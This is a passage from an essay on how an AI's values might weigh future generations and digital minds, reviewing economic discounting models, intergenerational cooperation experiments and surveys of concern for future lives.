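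Giving future people direct standing would make their protection depend less on living people's concern, but it would also create new opportunities for manipulation. Baum cites efforts to influence who is born, including Israel's fertility policies, which aimed partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilization of particular groups in many countries. If an AI counted the predicted wishes of people not yet born, a government could gain influence by persuading the AI that the country's population would grow, even before any extra children were born. If the AI counted digital minds once they existed, a company could gain influence by copying software. Someone who hacked one widely copied mind might change millions of votes at once.

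Giving each group a fixed share of the weight would make it less rewarding to create minds to gain influence. Counting only welfare would remove the reason to copy voters for their opinions, but a company could still create very happy minds to attract resources. Designers could give no weight to minds created to gain influence, but those minds would have done nothing wrong.

Direct standing could also go badly wrong by accident. Moret favours including all sentient beings in principle but is unsure whether anyone should try it in practice, partly because of near misses. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognize that they were suffering. In a worse case, a programming error might reverse its goal, so that it did the opposite of what those beings wanted. An AI that had never counted digital minds would be less likely to create so many of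 them.

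## Economic models of altruism with and without direct weight

Economists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether governments should weigh future people's welfare directly or only through the concern of people alive today. They model that concern as a number and work out what a planner would do with it. They can then give later generations some weight of their own in the same model and compare the two approaches exactly.

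### Marglin's axiom

In 1963 the American economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On this view, future people count only to the extent that living people care about them. Feng and Ke (2018) note in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* that the economists Otto Eckstein and Joe Bain held a similar view.

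According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, some analysts concluded that governments should discount future benefits as individuals do in private decisions. For twenty years, the United States government required public investments to return 10 percent a year. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, calculates that at that rate a benefit fifty years away is worth less than a hundredth of the same benefit today.

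In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit replies that this argument from democracy confuses whether people are right to care less about the remote effects of their policies with whether a government should override them if they do. A democrat may think the majority should decide without thinking it is right. If most voters wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, this would not show that they were right not to care. In a 1992 essay, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen added that an appeal to democracy does not settle the question when the people affected have no vote.

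Marglin's axiom is about who makes the decision, and living voters could still decide to count future people's welfare directly.

Marglin also did not think that private saving shows how much people care. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, credit him and the economist Amartya Sen with showing that people may vote for more generous policies than they would choose alone. Suppose two parents each value their own child's welfare at 0.3 times their own welfare, and the other parent's child's welfare at 0.2 times. (The numbers are invented, and leave out any concern the parents have for each other.) By giving up 1 unit, either parent can provide their own child with 2.5. A parent acting alone values this at 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit given up, so neither saves. If both save, each also gains 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 from the other child's benefit. The total of 1.25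 is more than the 1 unit given up, so both would vote for a law that forced them to save.

Nesje (2022), in *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, estimates how much people's concern for other families' descendants could raise the weight given to future welfare. The economist William Nordhaus, who infers people's concern for the future from their saving in his climate models, discounts future welfare at 1.5 percent a year. If concern for other families' descendants adds 10 percent to the concern that saving reveals, the rate falls to 1.2 percent, and welfare a century from now counts for 34 percent more. If it adds 20 percent, the rate falls to 0.9 percent and the increase is 81 percent. These increases don't require giving future generations direct standing, but an AI that learned how much people care about later generations by watching them save would underestimate their concern.

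### How concern and direct weight combine

Suppose each generation's satisfaction equals its own welfare plus *b* times the next generation's satisfaction, which includes concern for the generation after that. Living people then value their children's welfare at *b*, their grandchildren's at *b*², and so on. If a planner counts only living people's satisfaction, the welfare of the generation *t* generations after them gets a weight of *b*ᵗ.

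Now let the planner count every later generation's satisfaction directly as well, giving generation *t* a weight of *a*ᵗ. The welfare of the grandchildren then enters in several ways. The planner counts the grandchildren themselves at *a*². The planner also counts their parents at *a*, and the parents care about them at *b*, which adds *ab*. The living generation counts at 1 and cares about them at *b*², which brings the total to *a*² + *ab* + *b*². For generation *t*, the same reasoning gives

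*a*ᵗ + *a*ᵗ⁻¹*b* + ... + *b*ᵗ = (*a*ᵗ⁺¹ − *b*ᵗ⁺¹) / (*a* − *b*).

Multiplying the left-hand side by (*a* − *b*) cancels everything except the two terms on the right, so the formula holds whenever *a* and *b* differ.

Take *b* = 0.5, so that people care half as much about the next generation as about themselves, and *a* = 0.9.

| Generation | Weight if only the living count | Direct weight | Added by earlier generations' concern | Total |
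|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

When the planner gives future generations standing, generation 10's weight rises from about 0.001 to about 0.78. Of this, 0.35 is direct weight, and the rest comes from earlier generations' concern for their descendants. The living generation still contributes only 0.001. Nearly all the concern comes from generations 1 to 9, who do not exist yet either, and it counts only because the planner has given them standing.

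At 25 years to a generation, the people who would use the mineral in 200 years belong to generation 8. If only living people count, the planner values their 50 units at about 0.2, less than the 10 units that living people could have now, and uses the mineral up. With direct weight, the planner values the 50 units at about 48 and leaves the mineral in the ground. Without direct weight, the planner would leave it there only if *b* were above 0.82, which means that living people and every later generation would have to care about their children more than four fifths as much as about themselves.

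Direct weight helps distant generations much less if it fades faster than concern. If *a* were 0.3 instead of 0.9, generation 10's weight would rise only from 0.001 to about 0.002. Caplin and Leahy prove more generally that, in the long run, the weights of successive generations shrink at the slower of the two rates. Direct standing therefore gives distant people a lasting advantage only if *a* is greater than *b*.

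Oddly, the table also gives generations 1 and 2 more weight than the living generation, which has a weight of 1. The same is true of generations 3 through 7. This happens because the planner counts the love each later generation receives from its ancestors but ignores the love the living received from theirs.

### A plan that ends in misery

A planner who counts only living people can treat later generations badly even when the living love their children. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) describes a model in which parents care about their descendants and the planner maximizes the first generation's welfare. Inequality then grows without limit, and everyone's consumption eventually falls towards zero.

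The problem arises because the planner wants to insure people against changes in their needs by giving more to those who currently need more. But only the people themselves know how much they need, so anyone could exaggerate. The planner can discourage this by giving a family less later if it takes more today. Since parents care about their children, they will accept this trade only if their need is real.

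Penalties fall partly on descendants, and a planner who counts only the first generation has no separate reason to help those descendants recover. When a family has a run of bad luck, its children start from their parents' worsened position. Over enough generations, nearly every family's share falls towards zero, while a shrinking fraction of lucky families receives almost everything.

Farhi and Werning then give later generations a direct weight that is positive but shrinks towards zero for more distant generations. This makes the social discount factor, the weight the planner gives the next generation's welfare relative to this one's, higher than the parents' discount factor. However small the difference, consumption now tends to move back towards the average, inequality settles at a stable level, and nobody stays trapped in misery.

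The first generation in this model cares about its descendants, but it would agree to the plan in advance because the insurance is valuable and the ruin of remote descendants weighs little against it. The result depends on strong assumptions. Needs must be private information, and the planner must be able to bind every later generation to a promise made to the first. Real parliaments cannot do this, because their successors would cancel the debts of starving families. An AI whose goals nobody could change might keep such a promise for centuries. But an AI that could tell who was really in need would not have to tie children's welfare to their parents' claims to keep the parents honest.

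### Counting later points of view

Caplin and Leahy reach a similar conclusion for a single life. Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies a person's initial preferences. But people care less about both the past and the future than about the present. For example, nobody at thirty cares more about an apple they ate at three than about one they could eat today. Someone who spends freely at thirty therefore has good reason to regret it at seventy, when the pleasure is long gone and the money would be useful.

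Caplin and Leahy call the usual practice a "dictatorship of the present" because it gives one moment's preferences complete control over all the others. They prove that any compromise that gives weight to a person's later points of view discounts the future less than the person does at the start, as long as people discount the past or at least do not value it much more than the present. The proof also applies to generations, unless children care so much about their ancestors' consumption that they agree with their ancestors' priorities.

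A fairly small direct weight can be enough to stop a planner from discounting the future altogether. Using ordinary estimates of how much people discount each year, Caplin and Leahy find that each future year's point of view needs only a twentieth of the weight of today's. The same arithmetic works for generations with *b* = 0.5. If the planner gives the living generation a weight of 1 and every later generation a direct weight of one half, the concern of earlier generations supplies the rest, and everyone's welfare counts equally. This avoids the odd bulge in the table.

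These models assume that everyone in a generation cares equally about the future. Feng and Ke drop this assumption. Suppose Anna's family cares only about music, and each generation values the next one's enjoyment at 0.5 times its own. Ben's family cares only about forests, and its discount factor is 0.8. A planner who wants a single social discount factor might choose 0.7, which looks like a reasonable compromise.

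But a policy might cost Ben's generation 1 unit of enjoyment from forests and give the next generation 1.35 units. Ben values that gain at 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08, so he supports the policy, as does the next generation of his family. The planner values it at 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945 and rejects the policy. If the policy also improves music very slightly in every generation and leaves a few extra trees for Ben's later descendants, the planner still rejects it, even though everyone who will ever live prefers it.

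Feng and Ke think a planner should accept any policy that every individual in every generation prefers. They prove that a planner who follows this rule, discounts at a constant rate and ignores nobody must be more patient than the most patient individual, provided that people's tastes differ enough and the planner looks far enough ahead. If everyone had the same tastes, the planner would only have to be more patient than the least patient individual.

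This result supports discounting the future very little, as Feng and Ke point out. It also gives extreme people a lot of influence, because one family that cared almost as much about its remote descendants as about itself could set the minimum weight on the future for eight billion people. That would be a strange way to choose an AI's values. The result shows more convincingly that designers who give every generation standing cannot simply average living people's discount rates and expect the average to respect everybody's preferences.

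### When concern cancels out

Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, explains the odd bulge in the earlier table and removes it by counting past generations too. Suppose each generation cares only about its own welfare and its children's, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 again. Without past generations, living people have a weight of 1 and their children have a weight of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If we also count living people's parents, their direct weight is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because each generation has 0.9 of the direct weight of the one before. Their love for their children adds half of this to the weight of living people, raising it to about 1.56. The weight of living people's children is still 1.4, which is exactly 0.9 of that, so their relative weight is the same as it would be without altruism.

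If people also care about grandchildren and more remote descendants, the same thing happens once the planner counts a long enough line of ancestors. Each generation gets extra weight because its ancestors care about it, and with steady population growth this extra weight is the same proportion of every generation's weight. This holds only if *a* is greater than *b*. Otherwise, the preferences of remote ancestors dominate the calculation, and concern for descendants can become the only thing that matters.

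Real population growth is not steady, so Eden checks how much this matters using population figures from the distant past and projections of a slow future decline. She takes *b* to be only 0.067 per generation, based on how many children people choose to have and what it costs to raise them. When all generations have equal direct weight, ignoring people's concern for their descendants changes the annual discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even if the planner discounts later generations at 10 percent a year, the change is at most 0.15 percentage points.

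Eden defends letting dead people's wishes affect policy, arguing that if a planner's job is to satisfy preferences, a preference about what happens after one's death still counts. If the planner cares only about people's experiences, a father who dies believing that his children will do well loses nothing when they don't. But a planner who wanted to give fathers that comfort would have to promise to respect their wishes and then keep the promise.

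Leaving out the dead makes concern matter more in the short run. With equal direct weight for all later generations, ignoring concern would make the discount rate about 0.25 percentage points too high over 25 years and about 0.07 points too high over a century. Rates over the very long run would hardly change. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition leaves out the dead, so an AI that simply added future people to it would slightly favour the next few generations, with little effect on people in the distant future.

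In Eden's result, whether people care about the future stops mattering only if the planner already gives later generations enough direct weight. Without direct weight, the planner's decisions depend entirely on that concern. At Eden's figure of 0.067, living people would value welfare eight generations away at less than a billionth of their own, and the mineral would have to be worth about 25 billion units to the people of 2226 before the planner left it in the ground. That is probably too pessimistic, because people may care about humanity's future apart from their own family line, and the number of children they have does not measure this. Designers who use only indirect standing therefore need to know how large such concern is, while those who give enough direct weight mostly do not, at least when comparing benefits to different generations. Eden warns that concern could still matter for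 decisions about how many people will exist.

### Should loved people count twice?

The models so far count a future person's welfare once for that person's own sake and again for each person who cares about them. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine that would help either of two children equally. One child has ten doting relatives and the other is an orphan. If the relatives' feelings count, the orphan does not get the dose, and many people find this unfair.

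The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving preferences about other people's welfare out of the calculation. Eden summarizes the reason as a worry about counting the moral value of the same consumption twice. This worry is strongest when the preference expresses a moral belief. If someone supports saving the mineral because they think the people of 2226 matter, and the planner already counts those people, the supporter's belief adds no new welfare.

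The economist Debraj Ray has replied that parents take real pleasure in their children's happiness and suffer when their children suffer, rather than merely holding opinions about them, and that it is hard to say why this pleasure and pain should count for less than any other. Caplin and Leahy describe a similar disagreement about a single life. If a holiday brings pleasure in anticipation, while it lasts, and in memory, counting it several times is not a mistake. But if the pleasure occurs only during the holiday, and anticipation and memory merely affect how someone plans, a planner could reasonably count it once.

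If the planner excludes people's concern for others, generation 10's weight in the earlier example falls from 0.78 to 0.35 when the planner counts later generations directly, and to zero when it does not. A designer who accepts Dworkin's and Harsanyi's proposal therefore has to give future beings direct standing to protect them, because living people's goodwill no longer counts. The proposal also excludes malice, which would help with Yudkowsky's imagined majority who enjoy hurting artificial people. Even with malice excluded, an AI that gave the artificial people no weight would still let them suffer whenever this was useful to somebody.

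Eden thinks her result makes the dispute less important, because if all generations receive about the same amount of concern, it hardly matters whether the planner includes it. That is persuasive for successive generations of humans, but her model assumes that everyone within a generation is in the same position. Digital minds may have no parents, and perhaps nobody will love them. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5 and a long line of ancestors, concern multiplies each human's weight by 2.25. An unloved digital mind living at the same time would count for 44 percent as much as a human, even if the designers gave both the same direct weight. At Eden's much lower estimate of *b*, and with equal weight for all generations, the digital mind would count for about 93 percent as much. The case for leaving concern out is therefore stronger when nobody cares about some of the beings that the AI counts.

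### How much equal weight would demand

Even if direct weight is good for future people, Arrow argues that giving later generations full weight would require too much of the living. His calculation follows a model that the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. It assumes that output is proportional to capital, so the return on investment never declines. It also assumes that extra consumption does less good the richer people are, with θ measuring how quickly its value falls. At θ = 1.5, an extra dollar does about 35 percent as much good for one person as for another who consumes half as much.

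If every generation's welfare counts equally, the best plan lets consumption grow each year at the return on capital divided by θ. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and since output equals capital times its return, this requires saving a share 1/θ of output, whatever the return is. The estimates Arrow cites put θ at 1.5 or less, so the society should save at least two thirds of its output. For the best saving rate to be only a fifth, θ would have to be 5, which means that an extra dollar would do only about 3 percent as much good for a person who consumed twice as much.

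Arrow calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He gives a more extreme example, adapted from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose the first generation can give something up so that every later generation, forever, gets a tiny benefit. With infinitely many generations, the total benefit outweighs any finite loss, so however much the first generation has given up, it ought to give up more.

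Arrow concludes that planners should discount future welfare somewhat, and tentatively suggests about 1 percent a year. This does little to solve his problem. If capital returns 5 percent a year and θ is 1.5, a 1 percent discount rate still requires the present generation to save about 53 percent of output, down from 67 percent. Yet in the mineral case it reduces the 50 units to about 7, so the planner uses the mineral up, even though it would be worth five times as much to people in 200 years as to the living.

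Discounting by date also affects people who are already alive. The economist John Quiggin, in *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012), uses the overlap between generations to make what he considers a knockdown argument against any utilitarianism that discounts future welfare. At 3 percent a year, for example, the welfare of today's newborns when they reach 80 counts for about 9 percent as much as that of people who are 80 now. Both groups belong to the present community, so even someone who accepts Marglin's axiom has reason to find this odd.

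Parfit thinks that people who worry about excessive sacrifice should limit the sacrifice. He imagines that we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. Both would require the same sacrifice from us, but a discount rate could still lead us to prevent the minor one. A planner could instead give every generation full weight and refuse to take more than a certain share of output from any of them. This limit would address something close to Arrow's stated intuitive objection, and the planner would still save the mineral as long as the 10 units did not exceed the limit.

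Zuber and Asheim (2011) respond by changing how the planner adds up welfare. They rank generations by how well off they are and give less weight to those who are better off. If each generation is richer than the one before, this works like an ordinary discount rate, and the present generation does not have to impoverish itself to make rich descendants richer. But if people in 2226 are poorer than we are, they get more weight than we do. This seems to fit better with why Arrow's result is disturbing, since most of the sacrifice in his model goes to people far wealthier than those making it.

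A planner might also discount the future because it may not happen. *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’* (Mogensen 2019) reports that the economist Nicholas Stern uses a rate of 0.1 percent a year to allow for the risk of human extinction. Over 200 years, this rate reduces a benefit's weight by only about 18 percent, which is far too little to make the planner use up the mineral or to lower Arrow's savings rate to a comfortable level.

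Arrow's preferred solution is to accept that each generation may favour itself. People can recognize that all generations matter equally without feeling obliged to sacrifice themselves completely. Mogensen similarly argues that we may care more about our children than our grandchildren, and more about our grandchildren than their descendants, just as a man may care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking the stranger has lower moral status. This supports something like the fading concern in the economic models, but as a moral permission rather than a fact about what voters want.

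Parfit doubts that the weight should keep falling forever, because it is hard to see why we should care less about the sixteenth generation than about the fifteenth. He also thinks that kinship makes no difference when we inflict grave harms. For example, a government that expected its nuclear tests to kill several people should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Mogensen replies that relationships seem to matter even there, since someone who could divert a runaway trolley towards one person has more reason not to if that person is their own child. He adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say which people in the distant future we harm.

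On the first objection, Parfit's view seems more natural for an AI that has to act for centuries. Any special tie we have to our grandchildren has mostly faded after eight generations, so the people of 2226 are more or less strangers to us. Most of us think strangers count for something. If their weight levelled off above one fifth, the AI would leave the mineral in the ground.

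## Laboratory experiments on sacrificing for later groups

Economists can assume any level of concern for later generations in a model. To see how much concern people act on, experimenters give a group real money and let its members keep more of it or leave more for a group that comes after them. The later group cannot repay or punish the earlier one, so members who leave more end up with less money, whereas survey respondents can express concern without giving up any.

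### A pool that refills if people leave half of it

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed the intergenerational goods game in *Cooperating with the future*. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

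The researchers started 20 pools in which each member decided alone. About 68 percent of participants took 10 units or fewer, their fair share of the 50. But only four of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a full pool. Two full pools reached the third group and none reached the fourth. In most groups, a minority of heavy takers had depleted the pool.

In another 20 games, each of the five members proposed an amount, and everyone then took the median proposal. The pool survived to the end in all 20 games.

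Standard economic theory does not predict this. In most games about shared resources, even selfish people vote for restraint, because they benefit when the others hold back. In this game only later groups benefit from restraint, so a selfish person votes to take 20.

The vote worked partly because only three of the five people in a group had to hold back, instead of all five. Suppose everyone wants to take either 10 or 20 units, and without a vote, one person who takes 20 ruins the pool. If 68 percent of people are willing to take 10, five people picked at random will all do so about 15 percent of the time, while at least three will be willing about 81 percent of the time. The vote also reassures people who will hold back only if others do. The share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88 percent, and at that level at least three of five people will hold back about 99 percent of the time.

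The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five members ignore it, most pools failed again. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five members.

This is good evidence for indirect standing. The later groups had no vote and nobody to speak for them, but most participants already cared about them, and that concern protected them once a selfish minority could no longer override it. Participants voted for more generous policies than they would have chosen alone, as Marglin and Sen had argued people might.

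The result also depends on how the group combines its members' wishes. If three people propose 10 units and two propose 20, the median is 10 and the pool survives. If each person instead took the average, 14, the group would take 70 units and destroy the pool. An AI that averaged living people's wishes could therefore fail later generations even if most living people wanted to protect them. The median rule also destroys the pool if three of the five propose 20.

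Holding back required little concern for others. Voting for 10 units instead of 20 cost the voter 10 units and the other four members 40 in total. On average, four more groups would follow, and they would get 200 units in total if they all held back too. Someone who cared a sixteenth as much about each stranger as about themselves would be indifferent between the two votes.

Hauser and colleagues also ran the vote with only a 60 percent chance of another group. This lowers the expected number of later groups from four to one and a half and raises the break-even level of concern to more than a quarter. Yet each 10-point cut in the chance of another group reduced the share of surviving pools by only about 4.6 percentage points. Each ten-unit cut in the limit on what a group could take, which made voters give up more of their own money, reduced that share by 14.6 points. Voters seem to have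 reacted more to their own loss than to how many people stood to gain. If living people's concern generally works like this, it may protect a very large future population hardly better than a small one.

### A spokesman in the room

In the goods game, most people wanted to save the pool. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) used a game in which most people did not want to make the sacrifice, and tested whether someone speaking for later groups could change that.

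Groups of three students at a Japanese university chose between a selfish option and a sustainable one that paid 900 yen less. Each selfish choice took 900 yen off both options for every later group.

| Selfish choices by earlier groups | Selfish option pays (yen) | Sustainable option pays (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −900 |

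Each group had ten minutes to agree on an option and divide the money. In seven of the twelve chains of groups, the researchers asked one member, whom they call an "imaginary future generation", to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This member had no extra vote and shared in the group's money like the other two.

Groups without a spokesman chose the sustainable option 7 times out of 25 (28 percent), and groups with one chose it 21 times out of 35 (60 percent). The main statistical test treats these as 60 independent decisions, although each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Among the first groups in each chain, which had no earlier choices to copy, one of five chose the sustainable option without a spokesman and five of seven chose it with one. This difference is in the same direction, but it comes from only twelve groups.

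The spokesmen did not get this result by outvoting anyone. Ten of the 33 whose final opinion the researchers could identify favoured the selfish option themselves. More surprisingly, about 54 percent of the other members of their groups ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of participants in groups without a spokesman. In 72 percent of the groups without a spokesman, all three members had wanted the selfish option. If a spokesman's two colleagues had followed that pattern, they would usually have agreed with each other and got their way.

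So the spokesman seems to have worked mainly by persuading the others, or perhaps by embarrassing them. In the mineral case, this would raise *c*, living people's concern, and leave *w*, the direct weight, at zero. Researchers describe the method similarly. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (2026), a spokesman activates people's "futurability", their ability to feel good about putting future generations' well-being ahead of short-term gains. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation on Pro-Environmental Decision-Making* (2026) notes that research on these dilemmas has mostly tried to make later generations feel closer. Both approaches strengthen indirect standing, even though the spokesman looks like a representative.

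Kamijo and colleagues also worry that the students were trying to please the professors who ran the experiment. When a professor asks a student to speak for later groups, the student can easily guess what the professor hopes to see.

### The same game in Dhaka

The spokesman made no difference when researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, report on 396 residents, from managers to people living in slums. Groups that only discussed the choice took the sustainable option 31 percent of the time, and groups with a spokesman, called the "minister of future", took it 29 percent of the time.

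The researchers attribute this to the participants' general attitude to sharing. In a separate test, about three quarters of them preferred to maximize their own payoff or their lead over a stranger, while about 60 percent of the Japanese students had preferred to share. This explanation can fit with the finding that the spokesman in Japan helped most in groups with fewer generous members, because every Japanese group with a spokesman had at least one generous member, while about half of the groups in Dhaka had none. In Dhaka, groups with exactly one generous member chose the sustainable option 50 percent of the time with a spokesman and 14 percent without. Groups with a spokesman but no generous members almost never chose it. The numbers are small, but a spokesman may need at least one sympathetic group member to have an effect.

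Shahrier and colleagues then tested a stronger intervention. All three members of a group first imagined that they were the next group and discussed what they would ask the present group to do. They then returned to their real position and chose. If their choice differed from their request, they decided between the two by a secret majority vote. These groups chose the sustainable option 81 percent of the time, and groups with no generous members did so 80 percent of the time.

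This is close to Rawls's later condition that people choose the rule they would want their ancestors to have followed, but without the veil of ignorance. Participants in Dhaka knew which group they were in, and most groups still made the sacrifice.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran the role-play sessions in mid-2016 and took the other results from sessions in early 2015, so they did not assign people at random. Only the role-play groups could end up with a secret vote. The researchers also suggest, as one possible cause, that people may have disliked asking for one thing and then doing another. Group pressure is probably not the whole explanation, though. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, found that imagining oneself in the next position also encouraged sustainable choices when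 each person decided alone.

If a few minutes of role-play can have anything like this effect, supporters of coherent extrapolated volition have some reason to hope that ideal reflection would bring out much more concern than people normally show. But listening to a spokesman had no effect in the same city. How much people come to care may therefore depend heavily on how they reflect, which was Carlsmith's worry about idealized values.

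### Votes on behalf of later people

Other experimenters gave some participants an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups. This seems closer to giving those groups direct weight than appointing a spokesman is, because a vote counts even if it persuades nobody.

Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, used the same payoffs as Kamijo and colleagues but replaced discussion with secret votes. They combined the participants' votes into millions of simulated groups. When each member had one vote, groups chose the sustainable option about 9 percent of the time. The figure was 15 percent when one of the three members had an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups, and 17 percent when all three had one.

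Extra votes helped so little because participants cast only about half of them for the sustainable option. If each member had an extra vote and the rules cast it automatically for the sustainable option, that option would always get at least three of the six votes. It would then at least tie, and because a lottery broke ties, it would win at least half the time. In the first group of each sequence, a third of ordinary votes favoured the sustainable option. If ordinary votes stayed like that, it would win about 85 percent of the time. The gap between 17 percent and at least 50 percent comes from giving later people a weight that nobody can redirect, instead of trusting living people with their votes.

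Voting had worked almost perfectly in Hauser and colleagues' goods game. Katsuki and Hizen explain the conflicting results by pointing out that voting only carries out what the majority wants. In the goods game, taking too much destroys everything, and people can take a moderate amount without harm. In the Japanese game, a selfish choice only makes the next group somewhat poorer, and there is no moderate option. Most people were willing to avoid a catastrophe but not to prevent a gradual decline. If this is right, living people's concern may protect later generations better from sudden ruin than from slow depletion, although the two games also differ in other ways.

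Giving some voters an extra vote can also change how other people vote. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), two voters chose whether to split 1,500 yen equally with a third person, who represented the future generation, or to keep 600 each and leave 300. People with a single vote were less likely to choose the equal split if the other voter had two votes for no stated reason. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the second vote was for the future generation.

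University students rarely have children, and parents might use such votes more faithfully. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) tested this with 54 visitors to a university festival. The youngest participants played the future generation, and parents had priority for the extra votes. Voters could favour themselves, divide the money equally or favour the young person. The share of votes for the selfish option fell only from 53 to 48 percent, which could easily be chance.

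Five of the 18 extra votes went to the selfish option. These proxies may not all have been betraying the young, because the selfish option also paid the most money in total, so someone who simply added up everyone's payoffs would have chosen it. But all five had also voted selfishly with their own votes. The extra vote mostly reflected the character of the person holding it, and a written duty would have to correct this weakness of human proxies.

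After the researchers adjusted for age, parents were less likely than other adults to vote for the young person's benefit. The sample included only a handful of older adults without children, so this is weak evidence that parents care less. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* describes an earlier and much larger online experiment, in which 2,000 parents voted on how much to donate to organizations working for a better future. When parents of younger children could enter a second amount on their children's behalf, the resulting donation was smaller than when every parent had one vote. Both results are some evidence against the idea that parents' affection for their children will lead them to protect later generations in general.

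### Which later people get the help

In most of these games, the later group is made up of anonymous strangers. When participants know something about who is coming next, they treat some later people better than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total. People made more sustainable choices when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish ones when outsiders would. This happened both with groups the researchers created for the experiment and between Japanese and Chinese participants.

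Under indirect standing, later people would therefore do better if they resembled the living. Neither experiment involved animals or digital minds, but if people are less generous to a group that an experimenter has just invented, they may treat minds unlike any human even worse.

People also leave more for later groups when they might benefit themselves. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some participants had a 50 percent chance of getting the resource back in the next round. This increased cooperation, except when participants also heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect the chatter made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely. Living people have this kind of stake in the next few decades but not in the year 2226.

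### Contemporaries, small stakes and short delays

The later groups in these experiments are people who are already alive. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (2020), researchers divided twelve people who had come to the laboratory together into four "generations". Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that their students could see later participants in the waiting room. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* (2023), the next generation arrived about seven days later. We can't learn much from these delays about how concern fades over 200 years.

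The sacrifices are small too. Participants in the goods game could earn at most a one-dollar bonus, and each Japanese student gave up 300 yen, about three dollars, if the group shared its money equally. The Dhaka sessions paid more relative to local incomes, on average slightly more than a household earned in a day. Even that is far from a lasting cut in someone's standard of living. People might be much less generous if they had to give up a large part of their income.

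The games could also make people look less generous than they are. Hauser and colleagues note that real future generations will be our relatives, and people might do more for them than for strangers on the internet. But they add that later generations will probably be richer and may have better technology, which could give people reasons to leave them less. An experimenter therefore cannot simply scale the laboratory results up or down to estimate *c*.

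The later participants also exist no matter what the earlier ones decide, so the non-identity problem does not arise. The games therefore cannot show whether people care less about harm to someone whose existence depends on the choice.

The damage in both main games always begins with the next group. A participant who cares only about that group has a reason to hold back, which also protects every later group. The games therefore do not test concern about delayed harms such as the leaking waste. To test that concern, an experimenter would have to let one group take money that only the tenth group after it would lose.

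## Surveys of how much living people care about future beings

Survey researchers can ask how much people care about those who will live a century from now, which is hard to measure in experiments with real money. They can also ask about animals and digital minds. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Surveys can measure concern for later people by asking how many of their lives are worth one life today. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households that took this approach. In one version, the interviewer said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years unless the government acted. Respondents chose between a programme that would save the 100 people now and an equally expensive one that would save the 200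 people in 25 years, because the government could afford only one. A follow-up question offered a more attractive version of the later programme to people who had rejected it and a less attractive version to people who had chosen it.

| Years until the later lives are saved | Later lives equal to one life today (median) | Weight of one later life | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
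| 5 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 25 | 6 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 50 | 11 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 100 | 44 | 0.02 | 4% |

The break-even weight in the mineral case was one fifth, and the median respondent's weight is already below that at 25 years. Even if the weight stopped falling after a century, living people would value the 50 units only as much as about 1.1 units now, compared with the 10 they could have now.

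Respondents differed widely around the medians. When choosing between a programme that would save 100 lives today and one that would save 7,000 lives in a century, 47 percent chose to save the 100. About 10 percent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

Cropper and colleagues also asked people who always chose the present why they did. In the Washington area, 32 percent said people should live day by day, 31 percent expected new technology to save people in the future, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. Only about 7 percent said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

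Someone who expects technology to rescue future people may fully value those people's lives but be wrong about the technology. CEV would correct that mistake because it extrapolates what people would want if they knew more facts. New facts seem less likely to change the mind of someone who believes in living for today.

### How the wording changes the answer

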